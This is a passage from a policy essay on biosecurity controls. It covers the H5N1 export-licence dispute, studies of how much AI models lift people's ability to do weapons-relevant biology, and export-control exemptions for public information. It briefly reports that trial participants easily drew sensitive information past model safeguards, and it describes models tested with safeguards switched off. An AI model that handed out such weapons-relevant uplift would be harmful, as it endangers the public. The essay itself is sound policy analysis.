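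Scientists disagree about whether the ban is wise. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts say that limiting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a column for the campaign group Biosafety Now, and notes that no list of pathogens could anticipate everything research might produce. That is a good argument for a rule based on consequences, but researchers, institutions and reviewers must now judge what counts as a "substantial risk" or a significant consequence, and they may disagree.

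The policy has two large gaps. First, it binds only institutions that receive federal money. It encourages others to adopt equivalent oversight, though failing to do so may affect their eligibility for funding later. The White House acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require legislation. Second, purely computational research, including the use of models to design new biological agents, falls outside the ban unless it involves an entity of concern. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to create the agent. A federal grant can therefore still pay for a biological design tool, although the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

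### The bird flu papers

Before 2011, scientists had published several alarming results in full. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus more dangerous. In 2002 *Science* published a paper by American scientists who had made poliovirus without a natural sample, and a congressman introduced a resolution criticising the journal. In 2005 *Science* and *Nature* published work on the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people. Before publication, the US government consulted its new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing* records that the board unanimously recommended full publication.

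The board reached a different conclusion about bird flu. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a form of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to predict how influenza will behave in people. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it. A team under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had obtained a similar result by a different method. The US government had funded both teams.

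Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. *Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to NIH, which had funded the work, and NIH asked the advisory board for its opinion that October (Enemark 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*). In December the board unanimously recommended that neither journal publish the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it did so mainly because it thought the benefits for science and public health did not justify the security risk. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan under which certain authorised researchers would still have received the full details.

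Both teams reluctantly agreed to wait. In January 2012 influenza researchers declared a 60-day moratorium on this type of work, but it lasted a year. Participants in a February meeting at the World Health Organization recommended full publication because the results could help health officials monitor H5N1. In March the board considered revised manuscripts and reversed its position, though a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper.

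By this time export controls had made it harder even to discuss the research. WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that the US and Dutch governments had to issue special licences before foreign experts at the board's March meeting could read the new versions. The experts received paper copies, which they had to return. The controls had taken effect while publication was on hold. The board had asked the journals to wait, which made it harder to rely on the US exemption for published research. Orr's *How not to "run afowl" of deemed export regulations* notes that this exemption normally covers most life science.

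### The Dutch export licence

The board's reversal did not free Fouchier to publish. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop the paper, but their government had no law designed for this. However, the EU's dual-use regulation listed this type of bird flu virus and covered technology for producing listed items. *Science* is an American journal, so sending it the final manuscript would export that technology from the EU. In April 2012 the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence. According to Enemark, no European government had previously required a scientist to get one before submitting a paper to an international journal.

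Fouchier at first said he would publish without permission, Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?*. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) puts the possible penalty for doing so at six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. Fouchier then applied for an export licence under protest. The government held a closed meeting in The Hague and announced four days later, on 27 April, that it would grant the licence. *Science* published the paper in June.

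The Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, to establish that scientists did not need export licences for research papers. Its main argument was that the regulation exempts basic scientific research. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who had worked on his country's biosecurity code, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier had been inconsistent, since he had elsewhere described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Basic research is hard to separate from applied research in any case, because much of modern biology aims at both understanding and use.

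In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem upheld the government's demand for a licence, citing Security Council Resolution 1540 and the need to prevent proliferation. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* noted that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need permits.

The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds in the summer of 2015. The court held that the medical centre had nothing left to sue over because it had applied for a licence and received it, so the Haarlem court should never have heard the case. The judges did not decide whether the research was basic or applied, or whether the government had been entitled to require a licence, and the annulment removed the only judgment that had answered those questions.

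The Dutch government thought the proceedings had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen said most people involved still believed a scientist in Fouchier's position would need a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying for one. Following that advice is risky, because a researcher who refuses to apply must either leave the paper unpublished, possibly for years, or publish it and risk prosecution. The case therefore shows that a European government can make a scientist apply for a licence in practice, but it is weak authority for the claim that the law requires it.

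The case also exposed practical difficulties with licensing a manuscript. Van der Bruggen thought a paper in a Dutch journal formally needed no licence, because it would not leave the EU, even though readers elsewhere might see it online within minutes. He also found it hard to imagine scientists obtaining licences for conference talks and emails. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details while he waited, but he had already announced his first results in Malta.

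Once Fouchier had applied, the Dutch government also could only refuse the licence and censor the paper, or grant it and let everyone read the details. Enemark proposes a third option, a permit to send the findings only to selected recipients who need them to protect public health. The advisory board's plan for authorised researchers was similar. This might work for a few details that a small number of laboratories need. It becomes harder as the number of recipients grows, since any of them could pass the information on, and academic scientists would get much less credit than they would for a paper.

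### Why finished results are harder to control

Unlike controls on manuscripts, controls on pathogens and funding let the government withdraw something the scientist still needs. A laboratory that breaks the select agent rules can lose its registration, and one that breaks the terms of a grant can lose the rest of the money. After *Science* published Fouchier's paper, the Dutch government had nothing comparable to withdraw.

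Funding conditions can also cross borders. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes how the terms of NIH funding required Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam to comply with NIH policies and relevant US regulations. The Dutch export licence covered only Fouchier's manuscript and gave the Netherlands no say over Kawaoka's paper, which *Nature* published that spring. If the Dutch had refused the licence, readers would not have seen Fouchier's methods but would still have learned that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals.

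However, funding controls did not prevent the problem in this case, because neither Fouchier's team nor its funders had expected the experiments to succeed as they did. NIH had agreed to pay for the research years before the Malta conference, and the laboratory had upgraded its safety measures to do it. Fouchier had served on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code, and nobody accused him of breaking the rules that applied to the experiments. EVA GLOBAL (2024), a network of virus collections, acknowledges in its guidelines that concerns about misuse "often only arise at the moment of publication". Funders can stop work if they recognise the danger beforehand, but research sometimes produces dangerous results that nobody predicted.

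The H5N1 case is also some evidence that publication controls can work for a time. The full methods do not seem to have become public between the Malta conference and June 2012, even though editors, reviewers, officials and board members in several countries had handled the manuscripts. A delay of that length, about nine months, could give a government time to prepare a vaccine or warn laboratories. But only two teams had the results, both depended on US money, and the teams and journals agreed to wait. The delay would have been much harder to enforce against a privately funded scientist willing to post the paper online.

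Possession controls have weakened for a related reason. Enemark points out that scientists increasingly share techniques for making a virus with particular properties, so they have less need to ship specimens. The 2002 poliovirus paper was an early sign of this shift. The select agent rules still apply to anyone in the United States who ends up with a listed virus, however they obtained it, but officials can no longer assume they will find every source by watching existing collections. Governments have therefore begun to look at suppliers of synthetic DNA as well.

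The July 2026 policy is much stricter about experiments than about papers. Researchers and institutions can lose funding if they break its rules, and safeguards for an approved project can include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript. The policy suggests only that journal editors "could consider" reviewing such papers more stringently. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), adds that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research. The policy does not change export control regulations, so American officials who wanted to stop a finished paper would still have to rely on laws that mostly exempt it.

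## If the knowledge is public, what does an AI tool add?

When the Dutch government delayed the bird flu paper, its officials could point to methods that nobody had yet published. By contrast, much of what an AI model tells its users is already in print. Critics of controls can therefore argue that scientists have published the facts a weapons programme needs and that an AI tool only repeats them. Restricting the tool would then deny nobody anything, since the same facts would remain in journals and on websites.

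Every step of this argument is open to doubt. Having the facts may not be enough to make a weapon, and an AI tool may do more than repeat them. Even a tool that did nothing else might save its user years of searching. The relevant measure is uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with the tool compared with what they could achieve without it. (Whether the law treats a model's answer as public is a separate matter, because an answer could be legally public and still be very helpful.)

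### What published facts leave out

Some of what scientists know is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as recognising that a cell culture looks unhealthy. If building a weapon depends on such skill, someone who had read everything written on the subject would still lack part of what they need.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for the importance of tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at American nuclear laboratories, who said they relied on judgement that newcomers learned by working beside experienced colleagues for years. The paper also points to the Soviet Union and Britain, which had detailed information about the American bomb but still needed years to make their own. It concludes that if designing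 and testing stopped for long enough, the skill might die out with the people who had it. The interviews are better evidence than the delays, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce nuclear material, which would have taken years whatever their physicists knew.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past weapons programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and Iraq. She argues that expertise belongs to teams as much as to individuals, and that it grows only where people stay together and talk freely, both of which secrecy makes harder. Drawing on her book, Sandbrink writes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and suspects that it has held back terrorist groups too.

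Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and a virologist with a doctorate, Seiichi Endo, but its biological weapons failed. One possible reason, according to Sandbrink, is that Endo may not have appreciated the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. Another is that he could not turn a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax into a dangerous one, although he had access to relevant written methods. The anthrax failure fits the theory of tacit knowledge well, but the confusion about the toxin does not, since any good textbook would have corrected it if Endo had known what to look up. Sandbrink found in 2023 that ChatGPT readily explained the difference.

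Tacit knowledge also takes several forms. Sandbrink expected AI to have the least effect on bodily skill, such as a steady hand with a pipette. But he thought AI assistants could supply some of the small adjustments to a method that nobody has written down, and some of the understanding that emerges when specialists from different fields work together. If he is right, evidence that past programmes lacked tacit knowledge does not show that a programme with AI would lack it too.

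### When open sources were enough

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn what a small country could do without access to secrets. It hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible.

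The physicists produced only a paper design. When they wanted to know how something would behave, they described a test, and experienced weapons scientists estimated the result. This spared them much of the trial and error that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought so important, and they did not have to obtain nuclear material. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about bomb physics protected little by the mid-1960s, but it did not test whether the team could have built the bomb. An AI system that explained the same physics today would presumably do little to help a state build one, as long as nuclear material remained hard to get.

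R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended the doubt from design to production in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). Export controls tightly restrict gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Kemp reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and argued that many states, including developing ones, could build simple models with little or no foreign help. In his view, supply controls cannot stop such states, so governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

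This argument is strong for states that can employ engineers, run workshops and fail for years before they succeed. Such states may need no outside help, which is consistent with the idea of tacit knowledge because their engineers acquire the skill by building. Libya, by contrast, bought centrifuge designs and parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan but had little to show for them when it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. A buyer without an engineering base may fail even with the drawings in hand. AI would matter most to a buyer like this, provided it could supply the missing skill.

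### Finding and ordering scattered facts

An AI model can provide four kinds of help, which people conflate when they claim that it only repeats published facts. It can find and organize scattered information, work out why an experiment failed, design something new, or do part of the work itself as an agent, a system that plans a series of steps and operates other software or machines. Only the first resembles repetition, and even there the evidence that AI helps people do more than they could without it has grown much stronger.

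Early tests did not show that chatbots add much to what people can already find on the internet. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, students without scientific training used chatbots to identify potential pandemic pathogens and ways to acquire them within an hour, but Sandbrink pointed out that no comparison group had tried to find the same information on the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, describes the controlled studies that followed. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet, which was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND had teams plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between plans written with and without a language model.

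Those models are now several generations old. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. The participants worked at a computer on eight sets of difficult questions and problems relevant to biosecurity, and spent up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also consult several leading models from 2025. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

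The comparison with experts somewhat overstates how well the novices did, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. The sample was also small, and participants knew which group they were in. But it is hard to attribute an effect this large to these weaknesses alone, and it contradicts the idea that a model adds nothing for someone who already has internet access. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using them to full effect. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

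Planning is closer to what a weapons programme needs than answering questions, and most of the evidence on it comes from the companies that sell the models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with having run such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or a version of Claude without its safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude provided a notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Anthropic called the decision precautionary, saying it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education.

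Anthropic has since tested people with more training. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, it asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise to write protocols for a demanding virology task. Those using the model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Unofficial notes on the system card, the company's report on its safety tests, also describe the failures. According to *RSP Evaluations*, protocols written with the model's help still contained an average of 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 with an earlier model, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial based on a catastrophic scenario, *CB Threat Models* records that no participant wrote a plan that graders judged both much improved by the model's help and credibly executable.

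Models now make both novices and trained biologists considerably better at written tasks. Even if every paper is free to read, a person who can ask a model for the material has an advantage over one who must find, understand and combine it from a hundred papers. It is much less certain whether this improvement carries over to laboratory work.

### Troubleshooting at the bench

Experiments frequently fail, often because the published method leaves something out. Of the kinds of help an AI tool could give, troubleshooting would therefore come closest to replacing an experienced colleague.

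On written tests, some models are better than most experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test presents practical problems from virology laboratories. Test-takers must select every correct statement from a list, and they get no credit for a partly right answer. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own areas averaged 22.1 per cent. That model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that some models had overtaken experts with doctorates at troubleshooting.

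Scores have since risen. Claude Mythos Preview reached 57.4 per cent in Anthropic's own testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 57.8 per cent, not counting questions it refused to answer, when the nonprofit research group SecureBio ran the test. OpenAI also has its own test, built from unpublished protocols so that a model cannot have read the answers. Scientists wrote its 156 questions about errors in methods they had used themselves. Astra answered 48 per cent correctly, against 36 per cent for an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of twelve. OpenAI reported this result itself and the expert group was small, but together with the virology results it makes it hard to argue that models can only reproduce what is in print.

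People still have to carry out the advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether they can. The study gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. They received objectives and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

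Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 people without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant, and no single task showed a significant difference across all participants.

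There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner. People with AI got further on average, and at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of them succeeded than of those without AI. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. The same model estimated a gain of only about 1.3-fold for the whole core sequence, although small gains on each task might be expected to multiply over a sequence.

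The participants' experience may explain why the gain was modest. Models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the harder tasks, and novices would have struggled to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because someone learning a manual technique needs to see it. Those who used AI more did no better than those who used it less. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

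The trial makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. However, most participants failed even though they did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which a real attempt would require.

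A smaller trial had much the same result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless peptide. No more than ten people took part, and the difference between those with and without AI was not significant.

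No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model, describes a small planning trial, claims no material uplift from it, and notes that the company's laboratory trials are at an early stage. The best evidence on practical uplift is therefore more than a year old, and on written tests newer models score well above those that Hong and colleagues used. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis by researchers who think people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and who found that current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. But the novices in Massachusetts lacked more than accurate guidance, and only a new trial with people doing the laboratory work could settle the disagreement.

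### Designing something new

An AI tool can go beyond public knowledge by designing molecules that nobody has described. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxicity and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidate molecules, some of them known chemical weapons and others new. But *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) notes that the toxicity of the new compounds was only predicted. Existing nerve agents are lethal enough for most purposes, so new compounds would help a weapons programme mainly if they were easier to make or fell outside the control lists.

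Biological design has advanced further since then, with laboratory results. Chan and colleagues describe AI-designed proteins that bound their targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than those produced by earlier methods. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2, genomic models trained on DNA much as language models are trained on text, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of these viruses were viable. Nobody has published a demonstration of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. The viable viruses were fairly similar to known ones, and a dangerous pathogen would need several further properties at once, such as spreading efficiently and evading immunity.

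General-purpose models are weaker at design than at answering questions, though estimates of the gap vary by test. OpenAI introduced several tests for Astra as stand-ins for dangerous design work, based mostly on unpublished experimental data. They ask a model to predict, for example, how a change to a protein will affect what it does. Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional threshold on every test, as did a version trained not to refuse requests. On a test about virus shells used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60, no better than its predecessor. On another, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, up from its predecessor's 0.30. OpenAI chose the thresholds itself after consulting outside experts and admits that setting them is difficult, so a model's distance from them is a poor guide to how much it could help with dangerous design.

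Other results are less reassuring. SecureBio found that Astra was the first model it had tested to generate designable proteins within the limits on time and computing power. The notes on Anthropic's April system card describe Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to nearly match leading experts on a sequence design task from Dyno Therapeutics. Neither model designed anything dangerous in these tests, but a language model that can operate specialised tools could add to the risk even if it is not the best designer itself.

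AI design tools therefore do more than repeat what is published, but that doesn't show that their designs are useful to a weapons maker today. Making and testing many candidate designs may take more laboratory work than copying a known agent, which favours people who already have laboratories. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and competent actors, such as state programmes, and nothing published since gives much reason to disagree.

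### Doing the work as an agent

If an AI system can do the work itself, the user's lack of skill matters less. Agents already do a good deal of computer-based biology. In SecureBio's tests, a version of Astra rebuilt biological AI models from the papers describing them and reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for its predecessor on the same six tasks. Someone might one day use this method to make a reasonably good copy of a design tool that had been described but not released.

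Agents can also operate laboratory equipment. Chan and colleagues discuss a benchmark in which every agent tested outperformed the median expert at tasks that included writing instructions for laboratory robots. In three trials with real equipment, a robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by an OpenAI model from 2025. Another system combined language models with a two-armed robot and grew cells about as well as people did by hand. Chemists have also used GPT-4, connected to automated equipment, to plan and carry out ordinary reactions. Another system, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments.

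These results bear on tacit knowledge because a robot that handles liquids accurately can replace a skill that novices find hard. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may not apply to AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work. But the demonstrations involved well-defined tasks in equipped laboratories, with experts nearby to set up the machines. They also had no comparison group, so they cannot be used to estimate uplift. For now, people with money, equipment and some training are best able to exploit such a system. A lone novice has no robot, and buying one would be a physical transaction that a government could monitor.

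### How much uplift would justify a control?

The benefit of restricting an AI tool depends on how many people would attempt a weapon, how likely they are to succeed without AI, how much AI raises that chance (the uplift), and how much of the increase the restriction removes. Uplift alone therefore does not settle the critics' remaining claim, that restricting a tool denies nothing to people seeking a weapon.

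How much an uplift adds depends heavily on the starting chance of success, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 1,000 novices tried to make a biological weapon, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success, the expected number of successes would be 0.01, and a 1.4-fold uplift would add 0.004. If 20 trained groups tried, each with a one in 50 chance, the expected number would be 0.4, and the same uplift would add 0.16, or forty times as much. Even a fivefold uplift for the novices would add only 0.04. Nobody knows the true figures, but a ratio from a trial with novices cannot be applied to everyone.

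For novices, the uplift would have to be large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is informed guesswork, but a reasonable marker. A doubling of a risk that could kill millions would justify considerable inconvenience to legitimate users. The estimate from mid-2025, 1.4-fold with a plausible upper limit of about 2.6, is well short of fivefold. Absolute success rates matter too, since a fivefold rise from one in a million is less alarming than a doubling from one in ten. And if AI makes a weapon seem more achievable, as Sandbrink feared, more people may try, which would raise the risk even if each person's chances hardly changed.

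A much smaller uplift, perhaps 1.5-fold or 2-fold, would be enough for trained groups, because they start closer to success and can recognise a wrong answer. Such a group might be a few biologists with access to a laboratory, or an organisation like Aum with better management. The evidence is thinnest for these groups. Anthropic's virology trial implies an improvement of about 1.7-fold for biologists with doctorates, but only on paper, and no published laboratory trial seems to have tested such people with and without AI. Anthropic has become more worried about its most capable models. In June 2026 it considered the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 limited for people who otherwise lacked the ability to make these weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up experts. It wrote the same month that the more capable Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors if it had no safeguards,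 although it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. These judgements rely heavily on small panels of experts, and outsiders have had little chance to check them.

The amount of uplift needed to justify a control also depends on how burdensome the control is. Requiring a licence for every foreign user of a general-purpose model would burden millions of people who have no interest in pathogens, so only a large and well-measured effect could justify it. Blocking a narrow set of answers, or checking the identity of people who want an unusually capable design tool, is far less burdensome. The present evidence about trained groups is incomplete but probably sufficient to justify these narrower measures, since the tool could spread before a conclusive trial is finished.

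States are the hardest for controls to affect. Most of those that would consider a biological or chemical weapon already have trained scientists, and Kemp's argument applies to them with some force, because a government that can develop the skill itself will at most lose time when others withhold a tool. Help with known agents would add little to such a programme, but a design tool that made biological weapons more predictable could matter much more. Sandbrink notes that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they did not keep well and might have harmed its own troops, and that Iraq probably held back partly because it was unsure its own would work. Controls aimed at a state would therefore be worthwhile mainly for tools that offered a new capability of that sort, and only while the state could neither build nor download an equivalent.

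## Does the law exempt public information, and does an AI answer count as public?

Export controls on technology exclude information that is already public, so an AI tool can greatly help someone without telling them anything the law restricts. This exclusion is easy to apply to a journal article but harder to apply to a model's answer, which may restate published work, combine it into something new or draw on unpublished data, often with no sign of which.

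### How the rules define public information

The Australia Group's list of biological equipment also covers technology "directly associated with" the listed pathogens, toxins and equipment. It exempts information "in the public domain", "basic scientific research" and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Information is in the public domain if someone has made it available without restricting how others may pass it on. Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a textbook qualifies even though readers may not reprint it. Basic scientific research means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

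European law uses the same definitions. The EU's current list, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), applies all three exceptions to chemical and biological technology, but its note on nuclear technology omits the patent exception. The British version of the nuclear note, in *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009, Annex I* (2024), has the same wording.

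The American rules on dual-use items are more detailed. Under § 734.7 of the EAR, which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* reproduces, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. A manuscript also counts as published when its author sends it to a journal's editors or reviewers and intends it to become public. The same rule was already in official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), because the EAR did not cover technology that the transaction itself would make public. The EU definition covers only what someone has already made available, which helps explain why Fouchier needed a Dutch licence to submit his bird flu paper, whereas a scientist sending a similar manuscript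 from the United States would normally have needed none.

Section 734.8 also excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The results must be of a kind that researchers in the field ordinarily publish, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. This exclusion depends on the openness of the work, whereas the EU's research exception depends on its aim. A university project to develop a vaccine has a practical aim, so it may fail the European test and still pass the American one. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, warns that its scientists lose the exclusion if a sponsor has to approve their publications or if they accept limits on the citizenship of the team. An AI company can lose it just by keeping its results confidential. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that confidential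 test results, such as those from checking a model for dangerous biological knowledge, would generally not qualify as public.

The ITAR, which cover military items, define public information more narrowly than the EAR. Section 120.34 lists the channels through which information enters the "public domain", such as bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Posting something online is not a listed channel, although University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* treats open websites as sufficient. According to University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source*, anyone not under a restriction, such as a confidentiality agreement, can make EAR information public, but ITAR information becomes public only through a listed channel or with the State Department's explicit authorisation.

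Unpublished information can also escape control if it is too general to count as technology. For chemical and biological items, the EU list controls only the technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the features that put the item on the list. Large fermenters are listed only if they can operate without spreading aerosols. A design for their seals might therefore be controlled, but a general account of how to grow bacteria would not be, even if nobody had published it.

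### Why governments leave public information alone

The simplest reason for the exemption is that requiring a licence for a published paper would burden the people who applied for one without stopping anyone else from reading it. Governments also want scientists to share results. In 1985, President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD 189, that made it American policy to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify whatever was too sensitive to release. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* apply this policy even to research that no journal accepts, as long as it was intended for publication.

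Trade is another reason for exemptions. Companies publish manuals, file patents and sell software to the public, and requiring a licence for each of these would cost a great deal and add little security. The EU and Australia Group lists therefore also exempt most software that shops sell from stock without restriction, even though its maker owns it and charges for it.

The United States also has a constitutional reason to exempt public information. A rule that requires official permission to publish is a prior restraint, which the First Amendment allows only in extreme cases. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms regulations of the time were unconstitutional to the extent that they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing their ideas about cryptography. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes § 734.7 as putting First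 Amendment values into regulatory form. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects expression and scientific research, but governments may limit both by law if the limits are proportionate. The Dutch demand for a licence in the bird flu case suggests that this protection is weaker in practice.

### Nuclear data that is secret from the start

The United States treats nuclear weapons data differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the plutonium and enriched uranium that fuel them, or using those materials to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Data can fall into this category without an official reviewing it. The government reads the Act to mean that a physicist who works out a weapon design at home has created secret data, even if she has never seen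 a classified paper. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Livermore laboratory classified the bomb design that its young physicists had worked out from open sources in the 1960s.

Biology and chemistry have no equivalent. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials could not classify a privately funded discovery about a virus merely because it was dangerous.

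The courts considered the nuclear rule in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had written an article for a small political magazine explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced it together from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government asked a federal court to stop the magazine from printing the article. It accepted that some of the information was already public, but argued that the danger came from concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together.

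Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that March. He did not think the article would enable a reader to build a bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner, and that wrongly allowing publication could be far worse than wrongly blocking it. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeal court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, that contained much the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

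The injunction lasted about six months, and no higher court has decided whether the government may suppress weapons data that a private person derives from open sources. The government's argument about combined facts is still the closest thing in American case law to an argument for controlling what an AI model synthesises, but it succeeded before one trial judge, at a preliminary stage, under a statute that applies only to nuclear data.

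The Atomic Energy Act has no exception for data that a machine produces. If a model combined open sources into new information about weapon design, its answer would, on a literal reading, immediately be Restricted Data. This would be true even if the user were an American in the United States, because the Act isn't limited to exports. For criminal liability, the person who discloses the data must also intend to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or have reason to believe that the data will have that effect. A developer that didn't know its model could produce such answers would probably not meet that test. A developer whose own testing had revealed the problem would be at greater risk of liability, and the government could seek an injunction against it without prosecuting.

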